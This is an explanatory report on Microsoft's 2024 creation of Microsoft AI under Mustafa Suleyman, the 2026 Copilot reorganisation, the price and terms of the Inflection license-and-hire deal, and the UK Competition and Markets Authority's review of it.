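# Satya Nadella's March 2024 memo creating Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman

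## What the 2024 memo announced and how a 2026 memo revised it

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, created the Microsoft AI division on 19 March 2024 in a memo to staff, which the company published on its blog the same day. He put Mustafa Suleyman, who came from the start-up Inflection AI, in charge. On 17 March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman published a pair of memos that moved Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to another executive and left Suleyman in charge of building AI models.

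Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and left Google in 2022 to co-found Inflection. Karén Simonyan, another co-founder, was Inflection's chief scientist. He had earlier led work on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Inflection's best-known product was Pi, a consumer chatbot designed to be emotionally attentive.

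Copilot, by contrast, ran on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Microsoft used GPT-4 to launch Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine, in February 2023 and renamed it Copilot that November (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Microsoft also sold businesses a separate Copilot that worked inside Word, Excel and the other programs in its Microsoft 365 subscription.

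Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and signed agreements with the company instead of buying it. In this kind of arrangement, known as a license-and-hire deal, a company hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology, while the start-up continues as a separate business. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024) described the remaining company as giving up on Pi and turning to AI software for businesses.

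### The memo of March 2024

In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella defined the new division's work as Copilot and "our other consumer AI products and research". Suleyman became executive vice president and chief executive of Microsoft AI, joined the senior leadership team, and reported to Nadella. Simonyan became chief scientist and reported to Suleyman. Mikhail Parakhin already held a similar title at Microsoft, "CEO of advertising and web services".

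Nadella moved two teams to Suleyman. The larger, Parakhin's, ran the consumer Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge web browser. The other was the GenAI team under Misha Bilenko. Nadella also wrote that "several members of the Inflection team" had chosen to join Microsoft, while Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was hiring most of Inflection's staff. The two statements can both be true, but a reader of the memo alone would have pictured a much smaller transfer.

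Two executives kept work that an outsider might have expected Microsoft AI to take over. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for company-wide AI strategy, including system architecture and partnerships. Rajesh Jha, who ran the division behind Windows devices and Office, continued building Copilot for Microsoft 365, "partnering closely with Mustafa and team". Suleyman therefore received the consumer Copilot but no formal authority over the version that businesses paid for.

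| Area | Before 19 March 2024 | After the 2024 memo | After the memos of 17 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot | Parakhin | Suleyman | Jacob Andreou |
| Bing and Edge | Parakhin | Suleyman | No mention |
| GenAI team | Bilenko | Bilenko, under Suleyman | No mention |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Jha | Jha | Andreou for the product experience; three other executives for the apps and platform |
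| Company-wide AI strategy | Scott | Scott | No mention |
| Microsoft's own frontier models | No mention | No mention | Suleyman |

Part of this structure lasted only days. Parakhin had also been running Windows since the previous autumn, when its former chief, Panos Panay, left the company, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft once again merges Windows and Surface teams under new boss*. Later in March 2024, Jha wrote in another memo that Parakhin "has decided to explore new roles" and would report to Scott during the handover, according to CRN's *Microsoft Moves More Leaders Around After Suleyman AI CEO Hiring*. Windows went back to Jha's division. Suleyman got direct reports for search and maps, advertising, Edge and design. On paper, the first Microsoft AI was largely Microsoft's consumer web business, with a small, elite group of researchers from Inflection at the top.

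Nadella devoted a paragraph to OpenAI. He wrote that Microsoft would build computing infrastructure, including its own chips, to support OpenAI's plans for foundation models, and would build products on top of those models. He added that the day's announcement "further reinforces our partnership construct and principles", but did not explain how hiring the leaders of one of OpenAI's rivals would do so. The sentence seems meant to reassure OpenAI and customers whose software depended on it.

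Nadella did not mention Microsoft's payment to Inflection or the licence to use its models. CRN noted within the month that several news outlets had put the payment, which covered both the staff and the use of the models, at $650 million or more. Nadella also did not mention any plan for Microsoft to train its own frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and the only foundation models he referred to were OpenAI's. The division's remit included "research", which left room for such a plan, and Simonyan would have been an odd choice of chief scientist for a group that only built features on other people's models. But readers could not have learned from the memo that Microsoft meant to compete with OpenAI at making frontier models.

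### Consumer Copilot between the two reorganisations

In the memo, Nadella had asked for AI products "loved by end-users", but by early 2026 independent measurements of Copilot's popularity were poor. *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation*, by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, collects several of them. Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, put the Copilot app at 6 million daily active users in February 2026, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's Claude had 9 million in March, without an operating system or browser to promote it.

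A daily active user is someone who opens the app on a given day. The 6 million figure counts only one app and leaves out people who use Copilot inside Edge, Windows or Office, so it understates Copilot's whole audience, perhaps by a lot. But that audience would have to be more than 70 times as large as 6 million to match ChatGPT's figure, which also has omissions.

Recon Analytics, a research firm, used a narrower measure, paid chatbot subscriptions. Copilot's share of paying subscribers fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, when ChatGPT held 55.2% and Gemini 15.7%. Because the market was growing, Copilot may not have lost subscribers, but its rivals were gaining them faster. Bing also trailed Google in search, with about 5% of the market in February 2026 compared with Google's 90%, according to the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter.

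Microsoft's own numbers look much better but are harder to interpret. On the company's January 2026 earnings call, Nadella called Copilot "a true daily habit" and said that daily active users had risen tenfold in a year. SAMexpert reports the multiple without a starting number, and it is unclear whether Nadella meant the consumer product, the business product or both. Sensor Tower's 6 million cannot be the base of the growth, although SAMexpert presents it that way, because it is a later figure from a different measurer. If the tenfold rise applied to the consumer app, the app would have had about 600,000 daily users at the start of 2025, nearly a year into Suleyman's tenure.

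The only firm total Microsoft gave on that call was 15 million paid seats for the business version, or about 3.3% of some 450 million commercial users of Microsoft 365. A seat is a licence that an employer pays for, whether or not the employee uses it. Sales of this version, which the 2024 memo had left with Jha, then picked up. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy*, put the paying share at about 4.5% in June and wrote that the free consumer version still trailed "far behind" ChatGPT. By October Copilot had over 30 million corporate users, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to Parekh's summary of a report in The Information.

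### The memos of March 2026

Jha announced his retirement on 12 March 2026, after 35 years at Microsoft. CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* lists four of his subordinates who would report directly to Nadella: Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna, Pavan Davuluri and Ryan Roslansky. Nadella had divided Copilot in 2024 between Jha, who was responsible for the business product, and Suleyman, who was responsible for the consumer one, and now one of the two was leaving.

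Five days later, Nadella and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot would become a single effort with four parts: the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models. Jacob Andreou took charge of the Copilot experience, which covered design, product, growth and engineering for both consumer and commercial customers. Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna jointly led the platform and the apps, and Suleyman led the models.

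Andreou, a former head of product and growth at Snap, had joined Microsoft AI in 2025 and worked under Suleyman. He now reported to Nadella, with a "dotted line", or secondary advisory reporting relationship, to Suleyman. Suleyman no longer led Copilot, although the headline of the 2024 announcement had said he "joins Microsoft to lead Copilot". He kept his title, still reported to Nadella, and wrote that he would stay involved in much of the division's daily business.

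Nadella gave practical reasons for the attention to models. He wanted them to do well in evaluations, meet the needs of businesses and cut "COGS", the cost of goods sold, which for an AI product is largely the cost of running the model each time a customer uses it. He listed research breakthroughs last. Suleyman put superintelligence first. He wrote that he "came to Microsoft with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence" and that "everything else follows from this". The term usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

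That is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft and Suleyman said in 2024. Nadella's memo that year does not mention superintelligence and defines the division by its consumer products. Suleyman's post on X, quoted in Android Central's *Microsoft nabs Google DeepMind co-founder to lead its AI mission*, also emphasized consumer products: "I'll be leading all consumer AI products and research". He gave Copilot as his first example.

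Suleyman's statements between the two memos suggest that his ambition grew, or at least that he disclosed it in stages. In April 2025 he said it was "absolutely mission-critical" that Microsoft be able to do AI "self-sufficiently" in the long term. In the same period he described the strategy as playing "a very tight second", letting other companies pay for frontier development and following three to six months later at lower cost. He announced a superintelligence team only in November 2025, after Microsoft had renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, and told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence".

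Suleyman's later account may still be accurate, because the word "free" could mean that the earlier contract restricted what Microsoft could build. If it did, he may have had the aim in 2024 but been unable to publish it. He may equally have adopted it later and then described it as the original aim, as executives often do when their jobs change. His 2026 memo is good evidence of how he wanted staff to understand the new structure, but weak evidence of what he and Nadella agreed in 2024.

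Outside accounts mostly followed the company's framing. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) presented the change as freeing Suleyman from product duties, at a time when Microsoft was rushing to improve Copilot and attract more users. Fortune (2026) saw it as a sign that Microsoft had become more serious about its own models. Fortune also reported a simpler reason for merging the teams, that Microsoft had confused customers by offering, at one point, more than a dozen different Copilots. Given the usage figures, the change could also be read less favorably, as Nadella taking a struggling product away from the man he had hired to run it. Nobody at Microsoft said so in either memo, and both readings could be true.

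### What became of the structure and the people

The new arrangement has continued to shift, mostly towards business customers. By late June 2026 Andreou oversaw 11,000 people, according to Constantin (2026), in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, and he was cutting surplus versions of the assistant. Microsoft launched the overhauled Copilot in September, and Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, saw the launch as a reset of the company's whole AI strategy. Roslansky announced his departure soon afterwards. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reports that the heads of Office and Teams moved under Lamanna and the design chief under Andreou. Lamanna's organisation then had about 25,000 people, according to Parekh. Not much remains of the consumer division that Nadella described in 2024, in which one leader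 was responsible for everything an ordinary user would see.

Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November 2026, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported his warning that AI's ability to improve AI is dangerous. He no longer runs the model effort alone. A week after the March reorganisation, he hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. By August, Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team, and he told Foley (2026) in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency.

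Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) named Simonyan among the leaders moving to the superintelligence team in November 2025, and Fortune identified Simonyan as the team's chief scientist. It is unclear whether Simonyan still holds that post a year later.

Parakhin left Microsoft within months of the 2024 memo. The Canadian e-commerce company Shopify made him its chief technology officer that August (The Canadian Press, *Shopify fills CTO role with ex-Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin*, 2024). He still had the job on 22 April 2026, the date 4o4-ai gives for his interview on the podcast Latent Space. Bilenko's present position is uncertain.

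### Reading a published staff memo as evidence

Memos like these are reliable evidence of who reported to whom, because Nadella had the authority to assign the teams and thousands of employees would have noticed an error at once. Each memo describes the structure only on the day it was sent, and Parakhin left the new structure within a month of the 2024 memo. The memos also show which aims Nadella chose to state, knowing that investors, rivals and OpenAI would read them. He put consumer products first in 2024 and models first in 2026.

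The memos also cannot establish why Nadella hired Suleyman, because Microsoft wrote them for publication. According to a note under Suleyman's 2026 message, the company "edited slightly" the text for external use. Nadella had every reason to be discreet about whether he wanted to improve a chatbot, insure Microsoft against OpenAI or keep Inflection's researchers from a competitor. Better evidence would have to come from papers that Microsoft's executives wrote for one another before the deal, and from what the company agreed to pay.

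## The terms and price of the Inflection deal

The fullest public description of the Inflection deal comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which collected documents from both companies during a 2024 investigation. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the terms, but the regulator removed every sum of money before publication. The prices come from press reports, which relied mostly on unnamed sources.

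### What the companies agreed

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, and they made commitments meant to keep Inflection's team together. Microsoft prepared papers on the deal for its board on 12 March. The companies signed part of the paperwork on 18 March, then completed and announced the deal the next day.

The other agreements depended on a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders, in return for a payment, gave up any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff. Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's employees only after the waiver was agreed. The CMA found that almost all of them moved, whereas Nadella's memo had mentioned "several members". Microsoft told the regulator that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

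Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection still owned its models and could license them to other companies. According to the CMA, the licence covered everything Inflection had that was relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots.

Two further agreements helped what was left of Inflection keep operating. Microsoft raised the limit on its existing line of credit to the start-up and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Inflection had also lost so many people that it needed help with its own technology, so under a transition services agreement Microsoft assigned some of the employees it had hired from Inflection to provide engineering and technical support for a limited period.

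Microsoft also took over computing clusters, but the CMA redacted the details and Microsoft's reason for wanting the clusters. Inflection had built its main cluster with the chipmaker Nvidia and with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and had described it as one of the largest in the world.

### The price

Within days of the announcement, The Information reported that Microsoft had agreed to pay about $650 million. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) soon gave the same total, citing one person familiar with the deal. Both reports broke it down into $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver.

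The following week, Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* put the waiver at $33 million and cited the companies as the source for the $620 million licence fee. It also reported that both companies declined to comment on the record, so they presumably confirmed the fee informally. The reports agree closely but may not be independent, because Bloomberg credited The Information with publishing the terms first.

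Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* comes closest to an official disclosure, but it mentions the licence without giving a price. It also reports revenue of $245 billion for the year, or about $670 million a day, so the whole reported payment to Inflection was slightly less than one day's revenue.

At $650 million, the deal cost Microsoft about $9.3 million for each of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. That figure includes no pay. The cost per person hired was a little higher, because not everyone moved to Microsoft. It would be lower if the models had some value to Microsoft apart from the people who built them.

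A source with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that the total was likely more than $1 billion, or over $14 million per person, once the pay packages for Suleyman and the other staff were included. That implies at least $350 million in pay. Suleyman's package included stock that he would receive over ten years, and it depended partly on his division's performance, so Microsoft may never pay all of it. A Microsoft source said the company also took into account how much of Inflection he owned, so some of his pay may have been a substitute for payment for his shares.

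Microsoft itself included the line of credit in the expected price, according to an internal paper of 12 March cited by the CMA. The Information put that line at $140 million, which would bring the total to about $790 million, excluding staff pay. But Inflection would presumably have had to repay anything it borrowed, so $650 million is the better estimate of what Microsoft paid the company outright.

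It is also unclear whether Microsoft paid extra for the computing clusters. In *This is Expensive Coffee*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that Suleyman had spoken of about 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's most sought-after chip. At roughly $30,000 each, they would have cost $660 million, and Siegler wondered whether the match with the reported price was a coincidence. It probably was, because Inflection seems to have rented at least some of its chips and could not have sold those to Microsoft. Bloomberg reported, in a story the South China Morning Post ran as *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, that Inflection was trying to shed computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave.

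### What the investors were promised

Inflection used the licence fee to help give its investors a modest return. The Information, as quoted by Siegler, cited a person involved in the deal as saying that investors in the first major funding round would receive 1.5 times their investment, and those in the June 2023 round 1.1 times. Taken literally, those returns would cost far more than $650 million.

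| Funding round | Amount invested | Reported return | Implied payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First major round | $225 million | 1.5 times | $337.5 million |
| Round of June 2023 | $1,300 million | 1.1 times | $1,430 million |
| Total | $1,525 million | | $1,767.5 million |

Even if Inflection had given its investors all of the $650 million, it would have been about $1.1 billion short. The Information suggested that the start-up had probably not spent much of the money it raised in 2023 and could use some of it to pay investors. To cover the whole shortfall that way, Inflection would have needed to still have 73% of all the money it had ever raised. That is unlikely, because it had trained several large models and, according to Siegler, was already looking for more money.

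An internal document seen by Fast Company makes full repayment in cash look even less likely. Inflection expected to spend $380 million to buy back its shareholders' equity. That would have repaid first-round investors in full and left $42.5 million for second-round investors, about 3% of what they were due.

Siegler guessed that part of the $1.3 billion had never been cash. Microsoft might have invested partly in credits for its cloud service, and Nvidia might have had a similar arrangement for chips. Inflection could have settled those investments by giving up unused credits. This would explain some of the gap. But The Information reported that the "vast majority" of the funding came from investors other than Microsoft, including Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Nvidia and Reid Hoffman, Inflection's third co-founder. Gates and Schmidt presumably paid in cash,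 since they had no computing power to offer.

Some investors may also have received nothing at the time. Microsoft, for example, had invested in both rounds and would have gained little by paying Inflection a fee only to get part of it back. No public list shows who received what. The reports also conflict on whether investors kept their shares. Fast Company describes a buyback, while McKay, in *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, says they could keep their equity. The multiples probably describe what Inflection promised accurately, but they are poor evidence of how much cash it paid out, and the $650 million cannot have been the only source of that cash.

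### What the licence was for

At first, it was unclear whether there was a licence. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) repeated a report by Forbes that Microsoft was taking no stake in Inflection and that no intellectual property was changing hands. Inflection did still own its intellectual property, but by the end of the week reporters knew that Microsoft was paying hundreds of millions of dollars to use it. Reporters, Microsoft and the CMA gave different accounts of why Microsoft was paying.

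The press reported that Microsoft had bought the right to sell Inflection's models to customers of Azure, its cloud service. After the deal, Inflection announced that other companies would be able to use its latest model, Inflection 2.5, including through Azure. But Microsoft could already sell OpenAI's models there, and McKay reports that Nathan Benaich, founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, asked why it needed Inflection's too. Microsoft later told the CMA that Inflection 2.5 was comparable to many competing models on standard tests, but $620 million was still a very high price for one more model.

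Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence to protect the people it had hired, because engineers who had spent two years building Inflection's models would inevitably use what they had learned, and without a licence someone could sue. A Microsoft source had given The Information much the same explanation in March 2024, before the formal investigation began in July. The source added that the company was worried about lawsuits from Inflection's investors and wanted the licence even if it never used the software.

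The CMA found that Microsoft's hiring of nearly all of Inflection's employees, with their know-how, and its right to use the technology they had built allowed the team to continue its consumer AI work inside Microsoft. The CMA also noted that Inflection's new staff needed help from former employees under the transition agreement, a sign of how much of the company's expertise had left.

Microsoft's explanation and the CMA's are compatible, since engineers who can reuse their earlier work without being sued can also continue it. But neither explains the price. Microsoft had already settled any claims over the hiring for about $30 million, and it is hard to see why protection for using the technology should cost 20 times as much.

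The most likely reason is that Inflection's investors wanted their money back. Shareholders were parties to the waiver, so Microsoft needed their consent, and the licence fee was a way to pay them without buying their shares. On this reading, much of the fee was in effect a purchase price. Venky Ganesan of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures took this view at the time, saying in a comment quoted by McKay that the largest technology companies would now make acquisitions through such deals. It was up to the CMA to decide whether this deal was legally a merger.

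### Reid Hoffman's two roles

Hoffman had an interest on both sides of the deal. He had co-founded Inflection with Suleyman and Simonyan and sat on its board. He had also been a Microsoft director since 2017, and had earlier co-founded LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Greylock, the venture capital firm where he was a partner, had invested in Inflection's first major round, and he had personally invested in the second. Weinberg, in *Microsoft’s Inflection Deal Spotlights Reid Hoffman’s Role*, saw the deal as typical of Silicon Valley, where the same few people are often involved.

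Microsoft disclosed the connection to its shareholders seven months later. Greylock's affiliates and a company called Reprogrammed Interchange each held less than 10% of Inflection, and Hoffman could be considered an owner of both stakes. Microsoft did not give a combined figure, which could have been anywhere below 20%. It said Hoffman had taken no part in the portions of board and committee meetings spent reviewing and approving the deal. He also stayed out of the Inflection board's vote, according to McKay. Microsoft's board still classed him as an independent director.

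Hoffman followed standard practice by recusing himself from the votes, and no public evidence suggests that he broke the rules. He still had an interest in the outcome, because Greylock would have made a 50% profit in about two years at the reported multiple. Microsoft's disclosure covers only the formal meetings and does not show whether he had any part in bringing the two companies together.

In a LinkedIn post quoted by Siegler, Hoffman wrote on the day of the announcement that "all of Inflection’s investors will have a good outcome today". He also expected "good future upside", which would make sense only if investors kept some of their shares. Those who had invested in June 2023, when Inflection was valued at $4 billion, gained 10% in nine months. This was better than the losses they might have expected from a chatbot with few users, but well below what they had probably hoped for.

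In June 2026 Hoffman said he would leave Microsoft's board later in the year to focus on Manas, his drug-discovery start-up, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026).

### Inflection and Pi after the deal

Sean White, a former Mozilla executive, replaced Suleyman as Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned the company towards business customers. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, running but capped free use in August 2024 to save computing power. White told Axios that few people would notice, because the heaviest users were sending many messages a minute for hours (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). Inflection also let users export their conversations, which made it easier for them to leave. Four days later, Microsoft pointed out to the CMA that Inflection was still running Pi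 and deciding its future.

Later that year Inflection released its Inflection 3.0 models and a product for companies that wanted AI adapted to their own data and policies (Maginative, *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*). The product ran on Intel chips instead of Nvidia's. By March 2025 White was focusing on practical business uses and much less on superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

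Inflection has since returned to consumer products. In July 2026 the company, still led by White, announced an updated Pi with better voice and memory, along with Pi Journeys, an experimental assistant for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers (Inflection AI, 2026). The new Pi runs on "custom fine-tuned models", meaning models Inflection has trained further for its own purposes, but the company did not say whether it had built the underlying models.

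## What the UK regulator found from internal documents

The CMA decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal probably counted as a merger in law but did not threaten competition enough to justify an in-depth investigation. Its officials had read internal documents that no reporter had seen, including presentations to Microsoft's board, Inflection's product plans and a transcript of the event on 19 March 2024 at which Suleyman told Inflection's employees about the deal.

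The CMA can compel companies to hand over documents. It sent Microsoft its first questions three days after the announcement. Suleyman gave evidence, including a "teach-in" for officials on what Inflection had been doing. The CMA also questioned investors, rival developers and businesses that had considered using Inflection's models.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the regulator invited public comments from 24 April to 9 May, opened its formal inquiry on 16 July, cleared the deal on 4 September and published the full decision on 24 October. UK law allows four months to send a completed deal for in-depth investigation, and that period would have ended on 19 July. The CMA extended it by 20 working days by agreement, and paused it from 9 May to 12 June because the companies had failed to comply with its demands for information.

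The case ended in phase 1, the first stage of a UK merger inquiry. At this stage the CMA asks whether something "is or may be the case", a much lower bar than proof. It applied that standard both to whether the deal was a merger and to whether it would do harm.

### Whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise

The CMA can review a deal only if it is a relevant merger situation, which requires three conditions to be met. Two enterprises must have come under common ownership or control. The target must have a large enough UK turnover, or the two businesses together must meet the share of supply test. And the CMA must act within the time limit. Inflection's turnover was too small, so the case depended on the first condition and the share of supply test.

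In UK merger law, an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and it need not be a company. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". The distinction comes from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a failed cross-Channel ferry operator. A company that buys equipment and hires people separately on the open market has acquired bare assets. It has acquired an enterprise if it gets extra value because the assets had already worked together in the old business. The CMA looks for "economic continuity", which means that some activity of the old business carries on under the new owner.

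The CMA found that by hiring about 70 AI specialists from one company rather than from different employers, Microsoft got a team that already had projects, priorities and ways of working and could start work on Microsoft's products immediately.

Microsoft objected that the employees had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, as people are free to do in a competitive labour market, rather than being transferred under TUPE, the UK rules that move staff automatically when a business changes hands. The CMA replied that the legal route did not matter, because the core of the team had ended up at Microsoft either way. It added that Microsoft made the offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had waived their claims. This is a good answer, because a company that is only poaching staff does not normally pay their employer for permission first.

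Microsoft also said it had set no minimum number of acceptances and could not have known how many people would join. The CMA thought Microsoft's willingness to hire only some of the team was to be expected when AI staff were so scarce. It also cited the two companies' commitments to keep the team together. Microsoft had clearly planned to hire the whole team, although it had no guarantee that everyone would accept.

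Microsoft also argued that Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property, and so controlled its own commercial future. The CMA answered that models and chatbots go out of date quickly, and that the rights to them lose their value unless a capable team keeps developing them. On this view, most of Inflection's value had left with its staff. Inflection's relaunch of Pi in 2026 suggests that the assets it kept still had some value.

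Microsoft's last argument was that Inflection had been an "AI studio", whose consumer chatbot was a proof of concept for products it would sell to companies, and that Microsoft had not continued that business. The CMA needed to find only that part of Inflection's activities had continued, and it chose the consumer part. Inflection's own documents also fit Microsoft's description poorly. The CMA saw very few from before the deal about products for companies, and those few described such products as secondary to the personal AI.

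The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence. The licence strengthened this finding, which did not depend on the computing clusters. The CMA's guidance already allowed for this possibility, but according to the law firm Weil, the regulator had never applied it to a deal of this kind. Weil called the decision a significant expansion of how the CMA uses its powers, but noted that many transfers of employees would still fall outside them.

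The legal reasoning in the published decision is easy to follow, but much of the supporting evidence is missing. The CMA removed what Microsoft's board expected the team to do and most of what Suleyman told employees they would build. Outsiders therefore have to take the regulator's word that the team's earlier plans continued inside Microsoft.

### How OpenAI brought the deal over the 25% threshold

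A merger meets the share of supply test when the merging businesses together supply at least 25% of a good or service in the UK and the merger adds to that share. The CMA has wide discretion over which service to consider and how to measure it. It chose chatbots and measured supply by UK visits to their websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. The figures came from the traffic-measurement firm SimilarWeb, and the CMA published them only as ranges.

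| Chatbot | Share of UK web visits, February 2024 | How the CMA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | Counted with Microsoft |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% | Microsoft |
| Pi | 0–5% | Added by the deal |
| Google Gemini | 10–20% | Competitor |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | Competitor |
| Nine others | 0–5% each | Competitors |

Copilot and Pi had a combined share of at most 10%, well below the threshold. Microsoft passed it only because the CMA also counted OpenAI's ChatGPT, which raised the combined share to 60–70%.

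Microsoft had picked the 14 chatbots on what it called an ad hoc basis, and SimilarWeb's data left out mobile apps and Copilot's use inside other software. But any chatbots missing from the list could hardly have changed the result. To bring a 60% share down to 25%, they would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 combined, which is more than twice as many as ChatGPT had.

Microsoft's better objection was that it had acquired no share of the chatbot market. The people it hired did not own Pi, Inflection still ran it, and nobody planned to move its users to Copilot. The CMA replied that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best available measure of the business that had moved. This was a weak argument, because Pi's visitors stayed with Inflection. But the test decides only whether the regulator may look at a deal, and the CMA noted that it is not an economic assessment.

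The CMA counted ChatGPT with Microsoft on the ground that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it "material influence" over OpenAI. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in UK merger law, and it is enough for two enterprises to stop being distinct. The higher levels are de facto control (the ability to determine a company's policy rather than just influence it) and a controlling interest. In September 2024 the CMA was still investigating the OpenAI partnership and said in a footnote that it had not reached a view on whether it could review the partnership.

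*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the CMA's decision of 5 March 2025, found that the partnership was not a relevant merger situation. Its reasoning supports the earlier calculation. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and still held it at a high level, but had not gained de facto control. There was therefore no new change of control to review, and it was too late to review the one from 2019. A footnote describes this starting point as consistent with the Inflection decision.

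Microsoft also acknowledged its material influence over OpenAI in a submission of 7 May 2024, which the CMA cites. In its Inflection decision four months later, the CMA cites a document also dated 7 May to explain why it counts Microsoft and OpenAI together, but it redacted the document's content. OpenAI had at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or de facto control.

The partnership inquiry also covered a similar episode from four months before Microsoft hired Inflection's team. On 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research laboratory. It then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him. Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within days, and Microsoft never set up the laboratory. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been influential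 in his return but had not driven it.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

After deciding that it could review the deal, the CMA asked whether there was a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, the harm it must find before it can block or remedy a merger. It looked at the simplest kind of harm, in which a company absorbs a competitor and can then raise prices, cut quality or innovate less. It considered this for consumer chatbots and foundation models, treating both markets as global.

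Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024, with substantially fewer visits than the ninth. The CMA gave Pi's share only as 0–5%, but it cannot have been more than about 3.6%, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai together had at least 75% and six other chatbots were also bigger than Pi. Pi's visits barely grew between January and April 2024, while those of many competitors rose clearly.

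Four months of web traffic is a short record for a product less than a year old, and the CMA acknowledged that market shares are of limited use in a field changing this quickly. It therefore also looked at whether rivals had been worried about Inflection. Few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection, and none showed Microsoft responding to its plans. Another company, probably OpenAI (the CMA removed the name), had occasionally described Inflection in late 2022 and mid-2023 as a possible competitor in building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In later documents, that company tended to stress how it and Inflection differed.

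Inflection thought that Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart. Most rival developers told the CMA that they did not know the product well enough to judge, and several said that other chatbots had similar abilities. Nobody had an objective way to measure emotional intelligence. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and management among its main advantages, and one of them also named its independence from the largest technology companies, which the deal ended.

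These answers are fairly convincing because they agree with Microsoft's internal documents, which staff wrote for one another before any inquiry began and which left out Inflection. Some competitors may have had reasons to play down a rival, or to avoid encouraging regulators to examine deals they might want to make themselves, but Microsoft's staff had no such reasons when they wrote those documents.

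There was less evidence on foundation models, because Inflection had hardly begun selling to businesses. Its website offered a waiting list for access to its models. One potential customer had considered testing them but thought that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities. Another could not name anything that made Inflection stand out. The CMA concluded that Inflection was not a strong competitor in foundation models either.

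The CMA found that Inflection's team had no "strong innovation capabilities compared to its competitors", although the team was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Microsoft. Microsoft was paying for what the team might do with Microsoft's money and computers, while the CMA was assessing how much competition Inflection had provided on its own. The CMA also concluded that Inflection was unlikely to have grown into a more serious competitor to Microsoft.

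Because the CMA counted Microsoft and OpenAI together, it also had no reason to ask whether Inflection's team might help Microsoft compete with OpenAI, a possible benefit of the deal.

### What the redactions hide

The published decision has the least detail on why Microsoft wanted the deal, because the CMA removed nearly all of the strategic reasons Microsoft gave it. The remaining text mostly lists things Microsoft did not want: a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Microsoft said buying Inflection outright was not an option because it would have produced no material synergies (savings or other gains from combining the businesses).

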